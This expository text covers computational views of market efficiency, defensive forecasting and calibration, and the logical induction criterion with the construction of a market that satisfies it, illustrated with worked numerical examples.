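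Traders who know that a price is wrong may also be unable to correct it. In 1997 Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny pointed out that professional arbitrageurs mostly trade with other people's money. Suppose a fund sells borrowed shares at $60, knowing they will be worth $50 in a year, but enthusiastic buyers first push the price to $80. The fund now shows a loss of $20 a share. If its clients take this for incompetence and withdraw their money, the fund has to buy the shares back at $80, which pushes the price up further. So arbitrageurs may have the least money to trade with when prices are most wrong. *A Computational View of Market Efficiency* (Hasanhodzic, Lo and Viola, 2009) cites related work from the early 1990s in which uninformed traders temporarily destabilize prices even though informed traders are present.

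### Efficiency relative to memory

Hasanhodzic and colleagues call a market efficient with respect to certain resources, such as time or memory, if no strategy using only those resources can make a substantial profit. A market may then be efficient for an amateur but not for a hedge fund with more computing power. They study traders who remember only the last *m* price changes and try to predict whether the next will be up or down.

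They prove that for every *m* there is a market that is efficient for traders with memory *m* but not for traders who remember one more change. In an example for *m* = 1, the price goes up or down by $1 each day. Fair coin tosses decide the first two changes. The third is up if the first two were in the same direction, and down otherwise. The cycle then repeats with new tosses. To a trader who remembers only yesterday's change, every change looks like a fair coin toss, so that trader cannot profit. A trader who remembers two changes can predict every third day and breaks even on average on the others, for an average gain of $1 every three days. The first trader therefore cannot exploit an even-odds forecast, even though earlier changes determine a third of the outcomes.

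A second result is that removing the profits of traders with short memories can create new profits for traders with longer ones. In the paper's model, a correct prediction shrinks the predicted price change by one unit, and a wrong one enlarges it. In one example market, a long-memory trader can gain 2 units per cycle, but can gain 4 after a short-memory trader has traded there. The short-memory trader has altered one half of the pattern but not the other, which allows a trader with more memory to tell the two halves apart.

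This result is about a very simple model in which traders act one after another and their effect on prices is fixed by assumption. "Gain" also means the number of correct predictions minus wrong ones, which can differ from money made. In one of the paper's examples, price changes of −1 and +1 are followed by −1 twice and by +2 once. Betting on a fall is right two times out of three, but a trader who sold one share each time would only break even, making $2 on the two falls and losing $2 on the rise. The result about memory does not have this problem, because all its price changes are the same size.

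### Efficiency and P = NP

Maymin (2010) makes a much bolder claim in the title of his paper, *Markets are efficient if and only if P = NP*. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. NP is the class for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that P does not equal NP, though nobody has proved it. If they and Maymin are both right, markets are not even weak-form efficient.

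Maymin considers strategies in which a trader decides whether to hold an asset based on the last *t* ups and downs of its price. With one asset, the best strategy is easy to find. The trader adds up the past returns that followed each pattern of *t* moves, and holds the asset after the patterns with a positive total. Maymin accepts that a market with only one asset could be efficient even if P ≠ NP.

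The difficulty comes from adding more assets and a limited budget. An investor must then choose which patterns to treat as signals to buy, so that the purchases fit the budget and the profit exceeds a target. This resembles the knapsack problem, which asks whether some selection of items fits in a bag and is worth at least a given amount. The knapsack problem is NP-complete, so a fast method for every case would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Maymin also assumes that investors look further back as the record grows, since otherwise the list of patterns would stop growing.

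These assumptions seem too weak to support the conclusion. A mispriced asset is an inefficiency even if nobody knows the best way to fit it into a budget, and the easy method for one asset already finds profitable patterns one at a time. Also, the knapsack problem is hard only when the numbers are very large. If prices are in whole cents, a standard method takes roughly the number of items times the budget in cents. For 1,000 items and a budget of $1 million, that is 100 billion steps, which an ordinary computer can do in minutes. Longer patterns create a different problem. Twenty years of daily prices cover about 5,000 days, and if investors look back a twentieth of that, or 250 days, there are 2²⁵⁰ possible patterns. Almost none of these ever occur, and those that do rarely occur twice, so the record offers little evidence about what follows them.

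Maymin argues that efficient markets would imply P = NP by describing how to make a market solve a hard logical problem. Each variable becomes a security, and buying it means "true" while selling it means "false". Each condition becomes an order to make any one of three trades and cancel the other two. Exchanges did not offer such orders across different securities. The argument also assumes that an efficient market would find any profitable way to fill all the orders together, which is a much stronger requirement than reflecting past prices.

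Maymin's data are suggestive at most. If longer records make patterns harder to find, unknown strategies should become more profitable as data accumulate. In his data, momentum trading, which buys recent winners and sells recent losers, returned −6.56% in 1927–1940, 3.65% in 1941–1965 and 5.10% in 1965–1989, while the database grew from 125,000 to 1,753,000 entries. But three periods are very few and, as he acknowledges, much else changed between them, including the computers that investors used.

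Maymin (2026), in *Markets are competitive if and only if P != NP*, takes his 2010 result as a premise. He argues that firms cannot sustain a price-fixing agreement if they cannot compute whether a rival has cheated, and concludes that no market can be both efficient and competitive. He explicitly assumes that no fast method does noticeably better than guessing on the cases that arise in the market. He says this assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP, which only guarantees that every fast method fails on some cases. His 2010 argument has no comparable assumption about the cases real investors face.

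A safer claim is that a market can be efficient for one class of traders but not for a more powerful one. This doesn't depend on whether P = NP, and it is the claim that a standard for bounded reasoners requires.

### From a market to a single reasoner

The fundamental theorem applies directly to a reasoner who posts prices for bets, because it depends only on the prices, not on who sets them. Efficiency relative to a class of traders also carries over, because a trader who finds a lasting pattern can profit from it until the prices change, whether a market or a single reasoner sets them.

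A reasoning program's prices include no risk premium unless its designer builds one in. Losing money doesn't make each remaining dollar more valuable to the program, so a price of 0.10 for "this digit is a 7" needs no adjustment for risk. Unlike a stock price, it can be read as a plain expectation. Trading costs are also absent. On an exchange, a one-cent error can last forever if trading costs two cents. A reasoner that charges nothing for trades can lose without limit through the same error if it repeats it often enough.

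The traders who test a reasoner may be programs that need no pay and have no clients who might panic and withdraw their money. In that case, neither the Grossman–Stiglitz argument nor the limits of arbitrage apply in their original form. But running the programs takes computing time, so a bounded reasoner still has to decide which patterns are worth looking for.

Stocks and bets on sentences also pay differently. A share's price tomorrow depends partly on what other people will pay for it, and they may be wrong for years. A bet on a sentence pays out or expires once somebody proves or refutes the sentence, whatever other traders think. Prediction markets, where people trade bets on future events, settle similarly.

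A market's prices move because people buy and sell. A reasoner has no traders to move its prices unless it simulates them, as a logical inductor can by running a market of programs. Otherwise, it needs another rule for changing its prices when they fail.

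## How can a forecaster with no model stay safe from a gambler?

A forecaster can stay safe from a gambler by working out what the gambler would bet at every possible price, then posting a price at which those bets cannot make money. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer described this method in *Defensive Forecasting* (2005). It needs no model of the events or assumption about their causes. It also gives a reasoner without real traders a rule for changing its prices.

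### The forecasting game

Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk's 2001 book *Probability and Finance* treats forecasting as a game with many rounds. In each round the forecaster announces a probability *p* for some event, such as rain tomorrow. The gambler sees *p* and chooses a stake *s*. Then both learn the outcome *y*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and the gambler gains

*s*(*y* − *p*).

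This is the familiar bet on a share at price *p*. The gambler buys *s* shares if *s* is positive and sells |*s*| shares if it is negative.

The gambler starts with $1 and may never risk going into debt. The French mathematician Jean Ville showed in 1939 that the gambler's capital can then serve as a test of the forecasts. If the forecast probabilities are correct, bets at those probabilities have an expected gain of zero, so the chance that $1 ever grows to *C* dollars is at most 1/*C*. A gambler who turns $1 into $1,000 has therefore found strong evidence against the forecasts.

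Ville also proved a converse. For any set of outcome sequences that has probability below ε according to the forecasts, some betting strategy turns $1 into more than 1/ε dollars whenever one of those sequences occurs. So if a statistical test would reject the forecasts, some betting strategy would make money from them. Suppose the forecasts are all 0.50 and the event happens ten times in a row, which has probability 1/1,024 according to the forecasts. A gambler who starts with $1 and bets everything on the event each time doubles their money each round and ends with $1,024.

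More cautious gamblers can detect weaker patterns. Suppose the event happens in 600 rounds out of 1,000 while the forecast stays at 0.50. A gambler who always buys a tenth of a share for each dollar of capital gains 5% when the event happens and loses 5% when it does not. Starting with $1, the gambler ends with 1.05⁶⁰⁰ × 0.95⁴⁰⁰, or about $6,350, regardless of the order of the outcomes.

### A price at which nobody gains

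Because the gambler sees the forecast before betting, the stake can depend on it, so we can write it as *s*(*p*). Defensive forecasting assumes that the forecaster knows this function before choosing *p*. It also assumes that *s* is continuous, so that a tiny change in the price never makes the stake jump. The forecaster then follows three rules:

- If *s*(*p*) = 0 for some *p*, announce that *p*.
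- If *s*(*p*) is positive for every *p*, announce 1.
- If *s*(*p*) is negative for every *p*, announce 0.

These rules cover every case, because a continuous function cannot go from positive to negative without passing through zero. Under the first rule, the gambler makes no bet and gains nothing. Under the second, the gambler pays $1 each for shares that pay at most $1, so the gain *s*(1)(*y* − 1) is zero or negative. Under the third, the gambler gives shares away, so the gain *s*(0)*y* is zero or negative. The gambler's capital therefore never rises, even if an opponent sees each forecast before choosing the outcome.

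Suppose a gambler thinks the chance of rain is 0.70 and stakes *s*(*p*) = 0.70 − *p* when the forecaster announces *p*, buying if *p* is below 0.70 and selling if it is above. If the forecaster announces 0.70, the stake is zero and there is no bet. The forecaster needs no opinion about rain, because it can work out the gambler's opinion from the stakes.

The price is also easy to find. In their tutorial on the method, *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025), Perdomo and Recht first check whether 1 or 0 is safe. If neither is, they search for a zero of *s* by repeatedly halving the interval between 0 and 1. Ten halvings locate the price to within about a thousandth.

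A forecaster can face many gamblers at once by adding up their stakes, since a sum of continuous functions is continuous. The rules then keep the gamblers' combined capital from rising. If 100 gamblers start with $1 each and none can go into debt, no gambler can hold more than $100. One gambler may still profit, but only from the others' losses. In *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols*, Vovk, Nouretdinov and colleagues extend the theorem to events with more than two possible outcomes.

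### Safe and always wrong

This kind of safety can be worth very little. Suppose the gambler's stake is the sum of the forecaster's past errors, *y* − *p*. The gambler buys if the event has happened more often than the forecasts implied, and sells if less often. This stake does not depend on the current price, so the forecaster announces 1 when the stake is positive and 0 when it is negative. When the stake is zero, any forecast is safe. Let the first forecast be 0.5 and the outcomes run 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on.

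| Round | Stake | Forecast | Outcome | Gambler's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | $0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | −$0.50 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 | −$0.50 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | −$0.50 |

From the second round on, every forecast is as wrong as possible, with a Brier score of 1, while a constant forecast of 0.5 would score 0.25. Yet this gambler never profits. The errors always add up to 0.5 or −0.5, so after *n* rounds the size of the average bias is 0.5/*n*, which tends to zero.

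Someone who notices the alternation can buy one share in every odd round and sell one in every even round. From the second round on, this gains $1 a round, because the forecaster is guarding only against the gambler who adds up errors. Now suppose the forecaster adds both gamblers' stakes together. In the first round the total is 1, so the forecaster correctly forecasts 1. The errors still add up to zero, so in the second round the total is −1 and the forecaster correctly forecasts 0. Every later forecast is correct too. Like the efficiency of a market, this safety is relative to a class of gamblers. The forecaster predicts the alternation only because one gambler in the class has noticed it.

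The forecasts of 1, 0 and 1 in the table repeat the previous outcomes. Perdomo and Recht show that the method always copies the last outcome if the forecaster instead starts with 0 and also announces 0 whenever past errors cancel. After *T* rounds the average bias is at most 1/*T*. They derive this copying without assuming anything about the next outcome, including that it will resemble the last one. Vovk and colleagues likewise found that guarding against overall bias leads to uninteresting forecasts, because the forecaster does the job "too well".

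### Gamblers who test calibration

More useful forecasts come from guarding against gamblers who bet only at certain prices. One such gambler bets only when the forecast *p* is close to 0.30. The weight *I*(*p*) equals 1 at 0.30 and falls continuously to 0 a short distance on either side. For each dollar of capital, the gambler buys ε*I*(*p*) shares, where ε is a small number. If the event keeps happening on clearly more than 30% of the occasions when the gambler bets, and ε is small enough, the gambler's capital grows exponentially.

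A limit on the gambler's capital therefore limits the forecaster's bias at this price. After *n* rounds, the capital is the product of the factors 1 + ε*I*(*p*ᵢ)(*y*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ). Suppose it never exceeds *C* dollars. Taking logarithms, and using the fact that ln(1 + *t*) ≥ *t* − *t*² when *t* is between −½ and ½, gives

ε Σ *I*(*p*ᵢ)(*y*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ) − ε²*N* ≤ ln *C*.

Here *N* is the sum of the weights, which is roughly the number of forecasts near 0.30. Dividing by ε*N* shows that the average error of these forecasts is at most

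ln *C* / (ε*N*) + ε.

With 100 gamblers who start with $1 each, *C* is 100. If ε is 0.02 and the forecaster has made 10,000 forecasts near 0.30, the bound is about 0.043, so the event has happened at most about four percentage points more often than forecast. A gambler who sells instead of buying gives the same limit in the other direction. Fifty such pairs, spread over prices from 0 to 1, force the forecaster to be approximately calibrated at every price it uses often, whatever the outcomes are.

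Vovk and colleagues simplify this method by letting ε shrink towards zero. The stake at price *p* then becomes a weighted sum of past errors, with the most weight on errors made when the forecast was near *p*. They tested the method on 1,000 random bits, followed by 1,000 zeros and 1,000 ones, and compared it with Laplace's rule, which forecasts roughly the share of ones so far. The two methods gave almost identical forecasts on the random bits. When the zeros began, the defensive forecasts fell fairly quickly, whereas Laplace's rule still gives about 0.25 after 1,000 zeros. When the ones began, the defensive forecasts rose again but lingered around 0.5. Because this was a single artificial sequence, it illustrates how the method behaves but doesn't show how well it predicts in general.

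Calibration rules out the forecasts in the table, because a calibrated forecaster who says 1 must nearly always be right. But a constant forecast of 0.5 is calibrated on the same alternating outcomes, and a gambler who sees the pattern gains 50 cents a round. Vovk and colleagues therefore let the gamblers' weights depend on other information as well as the price. If the weights depend on whether the round is odd or even, the forecaster has to predict the alternation.

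### Stakes that jump

The proof fails if the stake can jump from positive to negative without passing through zero. According to *On Sequences with Non-Learnable Subsequences* (2008), David Oakes presented the first sequences of outcomes on which deterministic forecasters cannot be calibrated. A deterministic forecaster makes no random choices, so anyone who knows its method and the past outcomes can work out its next forecast.

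Philip Dawid gave a construction in 1985, in a comment on Oakes's paper. An opponent makes the event happen if the forecast is below 0.5 and prevents it otherwise, so the forecaster is badly calibrated. A gambler who buys one share at prices below 0.5 and sells one at all other prices gains at least 50 cents every round. If the forecaster is a program, the opponent only needs to run a copy of it.

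Now suppose the gambler's stake changes gradually with the forecast, from buying one share at 0.499 to selling one at 0.501. The stake is zero at 0.5, so the forecaster announces exactly 0.5 and there is no bet. Vovk and colleagues show that against Dawid's opponent, defensive forecasts approach 0.5. The event happens when the forecast is slightly below 0.5, and does not happen when it is at or slightly above 0.5. Someone who can read the forecasts only to limited precision sees a long run of forecasts of about 0.5 and cannot detect that they are badly calibrated.

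Requiring a test to be continuous prevents tiny changes in the forecasts from causing large changes in the measured error. Ji and Gu (2026), in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, consider a sequence with equally many ones and zeros, on which a constant forecast of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated. If we change every forecast by a different tiny amount, the usual measure of calibration error treats each one as a separate group because no two are the same. Each group has an error of about 0.5, so the total error becomes proportional to the number of rounds. But the gambler in Dawid's example makes real money, so requiring continuity is harmless only if gamblers cannot act on the last decimal places of a price.

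### Forecasting at random

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster who makes random choices can be calibrated even under tests that jump. Suppose the forecaster tosses a fair coin to choose between 0.49 and 0.51, and the outcome cannot depend on the toss. The gambler from Dawid's example buys a share if the price is 0.49 and sells one if it is 0.51. Whether or not the event happens, the gambler is equally likely to gain 51 cents or lose 49. The average gain is 1 cent, instead of at least 50. If the two prices are 0.499 and 0.501, it falls to a tenth of a cent.

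The same approach works for other jumps in the gambler's stake. The forecaster picks two prices very close together, one on each side of the jump, and chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make the average stake zero. In *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting*, Vovk (2007) derives this random method from the continuous one by spreading the gambler's stakes across nearby prices, which removes the jumps.

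Randomizing works only if the opponent chooses the outcome before learning which forecast the forecaster has drawn. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) states this condition explicitly. An opponent who sees the actual forecast first can use Dawid's construction again, so randomizing gives no protection when people read a public forecast before deciding what to do.

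Even with this condition, calibration takes time. The error is the difference between how many times the event followed each announced probability and how many times it should have, added up over all the probabilities. Foster and Vohra's result limits the expected total after *T* rounds to the order of *T* to the power 2/3. Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Calibration*, explains one way to reach this rate. A forecaster who uses only *m* different probabilities has an error of order √(*mT*) from keeping each of them calibrated and *T*/*m* from rounding. The two are equal when *m* is the cube root of *T*. For a million rounds, that means 100 different probabilities and a total error of around 10,000, or 0.01 a round, ignoring constant factors.

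Nobody improved on the exponent 2/3 for more than two decades, until Yuval Dagan and colleagues lowered it by an unspecified amount in 2025. They also proved that no forecaster can guarantee an exponent below about 0.544. Zhang turned their existence proof into an efficient algorithm, and Dai and Fishelson obtained the first explicit figure, about 0.663. So far, the improvement matters more for theory than for practice, because over a million rounds, again ignoring constants, it reduces the error only from 10,000 to about 9,500. The lower limit is about 1,800.

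Forecasters can do much better on smooth calibration, which uses continuous tests and so treats nearby forecasts almost alike. Perdomo and Recht give a deterministic method whose total error over *T* rounds is at most √(2*T*), or about 1,400 for a million rounds. Ji and Gu prove that no method can guarantee an error that grows more slowly than √*T*.

Forecasters can also lower their smooth calibration error by not reporting what they know. A forecaster who honestly announces 0.5 before each of a million fair coin tosses will typically have a total error of several hundred, because heads and tails rarely balance exactly. Ji and Gu describe a 2024 result by Mingda Qiao and Letian Zheng in which the forecaster instead biases each forecast slightly to offset past errors. The smooth calibration error then grows no faster than a power of the logarithm of *T*, which is eventually far smaller than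 √*T*. These adjustments make the Brier score slightly worse on average, because it rewards honest forecasts.

### How good are the forecasts?

Perdomo and Recht present forecasting as bookkeeping, in which forecasters do well by correcting their past mistakes instead of foreseeing the future. They show that the resulting forecasts can be useful for decisions. Suppose someone always chooses the action that would be best if the forecast were the true probability. Under mild conditions on the losses, a suitable defensive forecaster can ensure that this person eventually does about as well, on average, as if they had always taken the single action that turns out best in hindsight.

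The forecaster can also do almost as well as the best of a panel of experts. Perdomo and Recht give a defensive method whose average Brier score after *T* rounds is at most ln(*N*)/(2*T*) worse than that of the best of *N* experts. With 100 experts, the forecaster's total score is never more than about 2.3 worse than the best expert's, however many rounds are played. If one expert had predicted the alternating outcomes perfectly, the forecaster's total would never exceed about 2.3, whereas the total in the table grows by 1 every round. But if every expert predicts badly, the forecaster may predict badly too, and the guarantee will still hold. Perdomo and Recht stress that such results are only as good as the baseline, here the best expert, and that nobody can guarantee in advance that the baseline will fit the data.

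*Defensive Boosting for Online Probabilistic Forecasting* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) describes a forecaster that guards against more demanding gamblers, who look for correlations between the forecaster's errors and either the predictions of many simple rules or its own forecasts. Guarding against both kinds of correlation keeps its average Brier score close to that of the best weighted combination of the simple rules, as long as the weights are not too large. In tests on four real data sets, its Brier score was the lowest on two, practically tied for the lowest on the third, and within 0.001 of a rival's on the fourth. The rival methods that combine many predictors took 20 to 66 times as long per round. These results suggest that defensive forecasts can be accurate in practice when the gamblers look for patterns that occur in the data.

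All these forecasters learn each outcome before the next round. A reasoner who prices unproved mathematical sentences may wait an unknown time for a proof, while traders combine bets on many logically related sentences.

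## What does the logical induction criterion demand, and how can it be met?

The logical induction criterion requires that no efficiently computable trader exploit a reasoner's prices. Garrabrant and colleagues call a reasoner that meets it a logical inductor. To state the criterion exactly, they had to define the value of a bet on a mathematical sentence while nobody knows whether the sentence is true, since a proof may come very late or never.

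### Markets and deductive processes

A market is a computable sequence of price lists, one for each day. Each list gives every sentence of some formal language a price, which is a rational number between 0 and 1. The definition requires nothing else, so the prices may be incoherent and may change for any reason. Garrabrant and colleagues picture the reasoner filling in a large spreadsheet, with a row for each sentence and a column for each day.

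A deductive process is a computation that publishes a growing finite list of proven sentences, day by day. In the standard example, the list for day *n* contains every theorem that has a proof of at most *n* characters in Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers. Another example is a community of mathematicians who add machine-checked proofs to a public database. The reasoner can read the list, but if it only waited for proofs, it would have no useful estimate of a remote digit of pi in the meantime. It therefore aims to set good prices for sentences long before the process proves or disproves them.

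### Plausible worlds

A world labels every sentence true or false. It is propositionally consistent if the labels respect "and", "or", "not" and the other logical connectives, so that "A and B" is true exactly when A and B are both true. The plausible worlds on day *n* are the propositionally consistent ones in which every sentence published so far is true.

Many plausible worlds are mathematically impossible. "The digit is a 7" and "the digit is an 8" can both be true in a plausible world until the published sentences rule that out. A general law and its instances are also unconnected at first, because the test treats any sentence that begins "for every *x*" as a single unit. In a plausible world, "for every *x*, *x* + 0 = *x*" can be true and "5 + 0 = 5" false until the process publishes that the first implies the second.

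These worlds resemble the personally possible worlds of Hacking and Pettigrew, except that the deductive process rules out worlds, so a reasoner cannot make the test easier by refusing to think. For any finite set of sentences, a program can also use a truth table to find which combinations of truth values are still plausible.

Garrabrant and colleagues give an example of a trader who knows basic arithmetic and thinks the market is too sure of Goldbach's conjecture. The trader buys four shares in "1 + 1 = 2" at 90 cents, sells three shares in "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 5 cents, and sells one share in Goldbach's conjecture at 98 cents. The trader pays $3.60 and receives $1.13, for a net cost of $2.47. The table shows the net value of the whole trade in each kind of world.

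| | Goldbach's conjecture true | Goldbach's conjecture false |
|---|---|---|
| "1 + 1 = 2" true | $0.53 | $1.53 |
| "1 + 1 = 2" false | −$6.47 | −$5.47 |

At first all four values are plausible. Once the process publishes "1 + 1 = 2", only those in the top row remain. The trader is then at least 53 cents ahead in every plausible world, although Goldbach's conjecture is still open.

### Traders

A trading strategy for day *n* is a formula for how many shares to buy in each of finitely many sentences, given all prices through that day. A negative number means selling. The formula can use prices, rational numbers, addition, multiplication, the larger of two numbers, and a restricted kind of division that never divides by zero. Any formula built this way is continuous in the prices, so it can't have the sudden jumps that made deterministic forecasters fail in Dawid's example.

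The strategy also records the cash that the trader pays or receives at the day's prices, so every trade is worth zero at those prices when the trader makes it. A trader can gain only if its shares turn out to be worth more than it paid, or if it later sells them at a higher price.

One simple strategy compares the price of a sentence A with the price of "not not-A", which is true in exactly the same plausible worlds. If A costs 40 cents and "not not-A" costs 55, the strategy buys 0.15 shares of A and sells 0.15 shares of "not not-A". The trader gains 0.15 × 15 cents, or 2.25 cents, in every plausible world, whatever A means. An expert on a forecasting panel has to offer a forecast, but a trader can contribute one small correction without trading on any other sentence.

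A trader is an infinite sequence of strategies, one for each day. It is efficiently computable if some program outputs the strategy for day *n* within a number of steps that is polynomial in *n*, such as *n*² or 5*n*³. This limit grows each day, but the polynomial is fixed for each trader.

### Exploitation

Let *T*ᵢ stand for everything the trader gains or gives up on day *i*, in both cash and shares, at the market's actual prices. Let *W*(…) stand for the value of a set of holdings in world *W*, where a share is worth $1 if its sentence is true in *W* and nothing otherwise. The trader exploits the market, relative to the deductive process, if the set of all the numbers

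*W*(*T*₁ + *T*₂ + … + *T*ₙ), for every day *n* and every world *W* plausible on day *n*,

has a lower bound but no upper bound. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

In the first example from Garrabrant and colleagues, a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share every day. Suppose the deductive process publishes the sentence on day 10.

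| Day | Shares | Total paid | Lowest plausible value | Highest plausible value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $0.50 | −$0.50 | $0.50 |
| 9 | 9 | $4.50 | −$4.50 | $4.50 |
| 10 | 10 | $5.00 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| 100 | 100 | $50.00 | $50.00 | $50.00 |

The trader's holdings are never worth less than −$4.50 in any plausible world, and after day 10 they gain 50 cents a day forever. The trader therefore exploits the market. This would be true even if the proof appeared on day 1,000,000, because the possible loss would be larger but still finite.

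The lower bound requires the trader's risk to be limited. Suppose the trader bought a share a day at 50 cents in a sentence that the process never proves or refutes. After *n* days, its holdings would be worth between −*n*/2 and *n*/2 dollars. The possible gain grows without limit, but so does the possible loss, and a reasoner who keeps an open question at 50 cents has done nothing obviously wrong.

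The lower bound must hold on every day, so a trader does not exploit the market if its possible losses grow without limit, even if it profits from every completed trade. Suppose the price of an unsettled sentence keeps swinging between 40 and 60 cents. A trader buys 10 shares at the low price and sells them at the high price, then repeats this with 100 shares, then 1,000, multiplying its purchase by ten each time. It makes $2 on the first round and $20 on the second. But before each sale, the shares might be worthless, so the trader's lowest plausible value is −$4 in the first round, −$38 in the second and −$378 in the third. These values have no lower bound, so the trader does not exploit the market. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this problem by having the trader hold at most one share. It then exploits the market, because it gains 20 cents from each swing and never risks more than 40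 cents.

### Bets that never pay

The second example shows why the definition values a trader's holdings in all plausible worlds instead of counting the money received. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that there are sentences of arithmetic that the usual axioms, if consistent, neither prove nor refute. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but neither A nor B alone. A trader buys ten shares in A at 20 cents each and ten shares in B at 30 cents each, for $5 in total.

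Until the process publishes "A or B", a world in which both sentences are false may still be plausible, and the trader would be down $5 in that world. After that, at least one of them is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10. The trader is then ahead by $5, or by $15 if both sentences are true. If it can repeat the purchase every day at the same prices, its gains have no upper bound, and it exploits the market.

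But the process never publishes either A or B. If a share paid $1 only when its sentence appeared on the list, the trader would never receive anything, and the reasoner would collect $5 a day. So a reasoner can be exploitable in this sense without handing over any money. Its prices are wrong because it sells a share in A and a share in B for a total of 50 cents, although the pair is worth at least $1. Here the criterion fits Skyrms's reading of the Dutch book argument, in which a bet only reveals an inconsistency, better than it fits the idea of a reasoner going broke.

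### Why traders need a time limit

If traders had no time limit, no computable market could satisfy the criterion, at least when the deductive process eventually publishes the result of every finished computation. Like Dawid's opponent, a trader could run a copy of the reasoner's program. For each day there is a sentence that is true exactly when the reasoner prices it below 50 cents on that day. The trader computes that price in advance, which tells it whether the sentence is true, and buys one share if it is true or sells one if it is false. It gains at least 50 cents once the process publishes the answer. If it waits for each bet to settle before placing another, it never risks more than 50 cents. Continuity does not prevent this, because the trader's order is a fixed number computed in advance.

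An efficiently computable trader cannot use this method if the reasoner's running time grows faster than any polynomial. The reasoner therefore needs more computing time than any trader it has to withstand. Garrabrant and colleagues limited traders to polynomial time mainly for mathematical convenience, and they note that a stricter limit, such as a fixed multiple of *n*² steps, would give a faster but less capable reasoner.

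### Listing the traders and limiting their losses

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for every deductive process there is a computable market that satisfies the criterion. Their proof gives a program that, like a defensive forecaster, computes what the traders would do at each price before it sets one. But the program has to handle infinitely many traders, many related sentences at once, and bets that may stay open forever.

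The program first needs a list of all efficiently computable traders. It builds one by listing every pair of a program and a polynomial. Each pair defines a trader. On day *n*, the trader runs its program on the number *n* and stops it when the polynomial's time limit for that day runs out. If the program has produced a valid strategy by then, the trader uses it that day. Otherwise the trader does nothing. The list therefore contains all the efficiently computable traders and no others. Time limits are used because no algorithm can decide in general whether a program always finishes in polynomial time, so the efficient programs can't be picked out directly.

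The program cannot simply pool these traders' orders, because a foolish trader's losses could hide a clever one's gains. It gives each trader a budget of *b* dollars and scales down its orders so that it never loses more than *b* dollars in any plausible world. Suppose a trader with a $5 budget has spent $4.60 on shares that may be worthless, and now wants two more shares at 50 cents each. In the worst plausible world, it has 40 cents of its budget left and the new order would lose $1, so the program cuts the order to 40%, or 0.8 of a share. Once the trader's original orders would have left it down $5 or more in some plausible world, the program permanently stops its trading.

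A budget has no effect on a trader whose plausible losses always stay below it. The trader that bought "1 + 1 = 2" was down at most $4.50, so with a budget of $5 it trades as before and still exploits the market. With a budget of $4 it would stop after eight days and could never gain more than $4. Since nobody knows in advance how much a successful trader will have to risk, the program includes a copy of each trader with every whole-number budget. If a trader exploits the market, its plausible losses have some limit, so at least one of its copies exploits the market too.

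### The trading firm

The program next combines all the copies into a single trader, which Garrabrant and colleagues call the trading firm. The copy of trader number *k* with a budget of *b* dollars gets the weight 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ, and the firm makes that fraction of its trades. Trader *k* joins on day *k*, so the firm combines only finitely many traders on any day. Each trader has infinitely many copies, but on a given day all copies with budgets above a certain size place the trader's orders unchanged, so the program can add up their weights and treat them as one copy.

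The firm's possible losses are limited because the weights shrink faster than the budgets grow. The copy with weight 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ can cost the firm at most *b* × 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ dollars, and these amounts add up to $2 over all values of *k* and *b*. So if one copy's holdings are worth *V* dollars in some plausible world, the firm's holdings in that world are worth at least

2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ × *V* − 2 dollars,

even if all the other copies lose everything they can. If *V* has no upper bound, neither does the value of the firm's holdings. A market that the firm cannot exploit is therefore safe from every efficiently computable trader.

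### Finding the prices

The program must still find prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing. With a single bet, if the firm's stake varies continuously with the price and goes from buying to selling, it must be zero at some price in between. With many sentences, the stake on one may depend on the prices of the others, so the program cannot set the prices one at a time.

Suppose the firm contains just two traders, and let *p* be the price of A and *q* the price of B. The first trader buys *q* + 0.1 − *p* shares of A, so it stops trading when A costs 10 cents more than B. The second buys 1 − *p* − *q* shares of B, so it stops when the two prices add up to 1. Both stop only at *p* = 0.55 and *q* = 0.45.

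To show that suitable prices always exist, Garrabrant and colleagues define a rule for adjusting prices. The rule adds to each price the number of shares the firm would buy at the current prices, which is negative if the firm would sell. It then replaces any result above 1 with 1 and any result below 0 with 0. If the firm trades in *m* sentences, the possible price lists form an *m*-dimensional cube, and the rule is a continuous function from this cube to itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, any such function maps at least one point to itself.

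At a fixed point, the firm cannot make money in any world, as in defensive forecasting. If it buys shares in a sentence, the rule raises the price unless it is already $1, so the price can stay the same only at $1. If it sells shares, the price can stay the same only at $0.

The theorem guarantees that such prices exist but gives no method for finding them. Applying the rule repeatedly may not find them. In the example with two traders, if both prices start at 0.50, the rule gives 0.60 and 0.50, then 0.60 and 0.40, then 0.50 and 0.40, then 0.50 and 0.50 again. The prices repeat this cycle forever and never reach 0.55 and 0.45.

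The program instead goes through all lists of rational prices one by one. For each list, it calculates the firm's gain under every assignment of true and false to the sentences involved. On day *n* it accepts the first list at which the firm cannot gain more than 2⁻ⁿ dollars. It needs this small tolerance because the exact fixed point may have irrational prices. The firm's greatest possible gain changes continuously with the prices, so some list of rational prices close to the fixed point must pass the test, and the search always ends.

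The firm can gain at most 50 cents on the first day, 25 cents on the second, and so on, so its total gain stays below $1 in every world. If an efficiently computable trader exploited these prices, the firm's gains would have no upper bound, so no such trader can exploit them.

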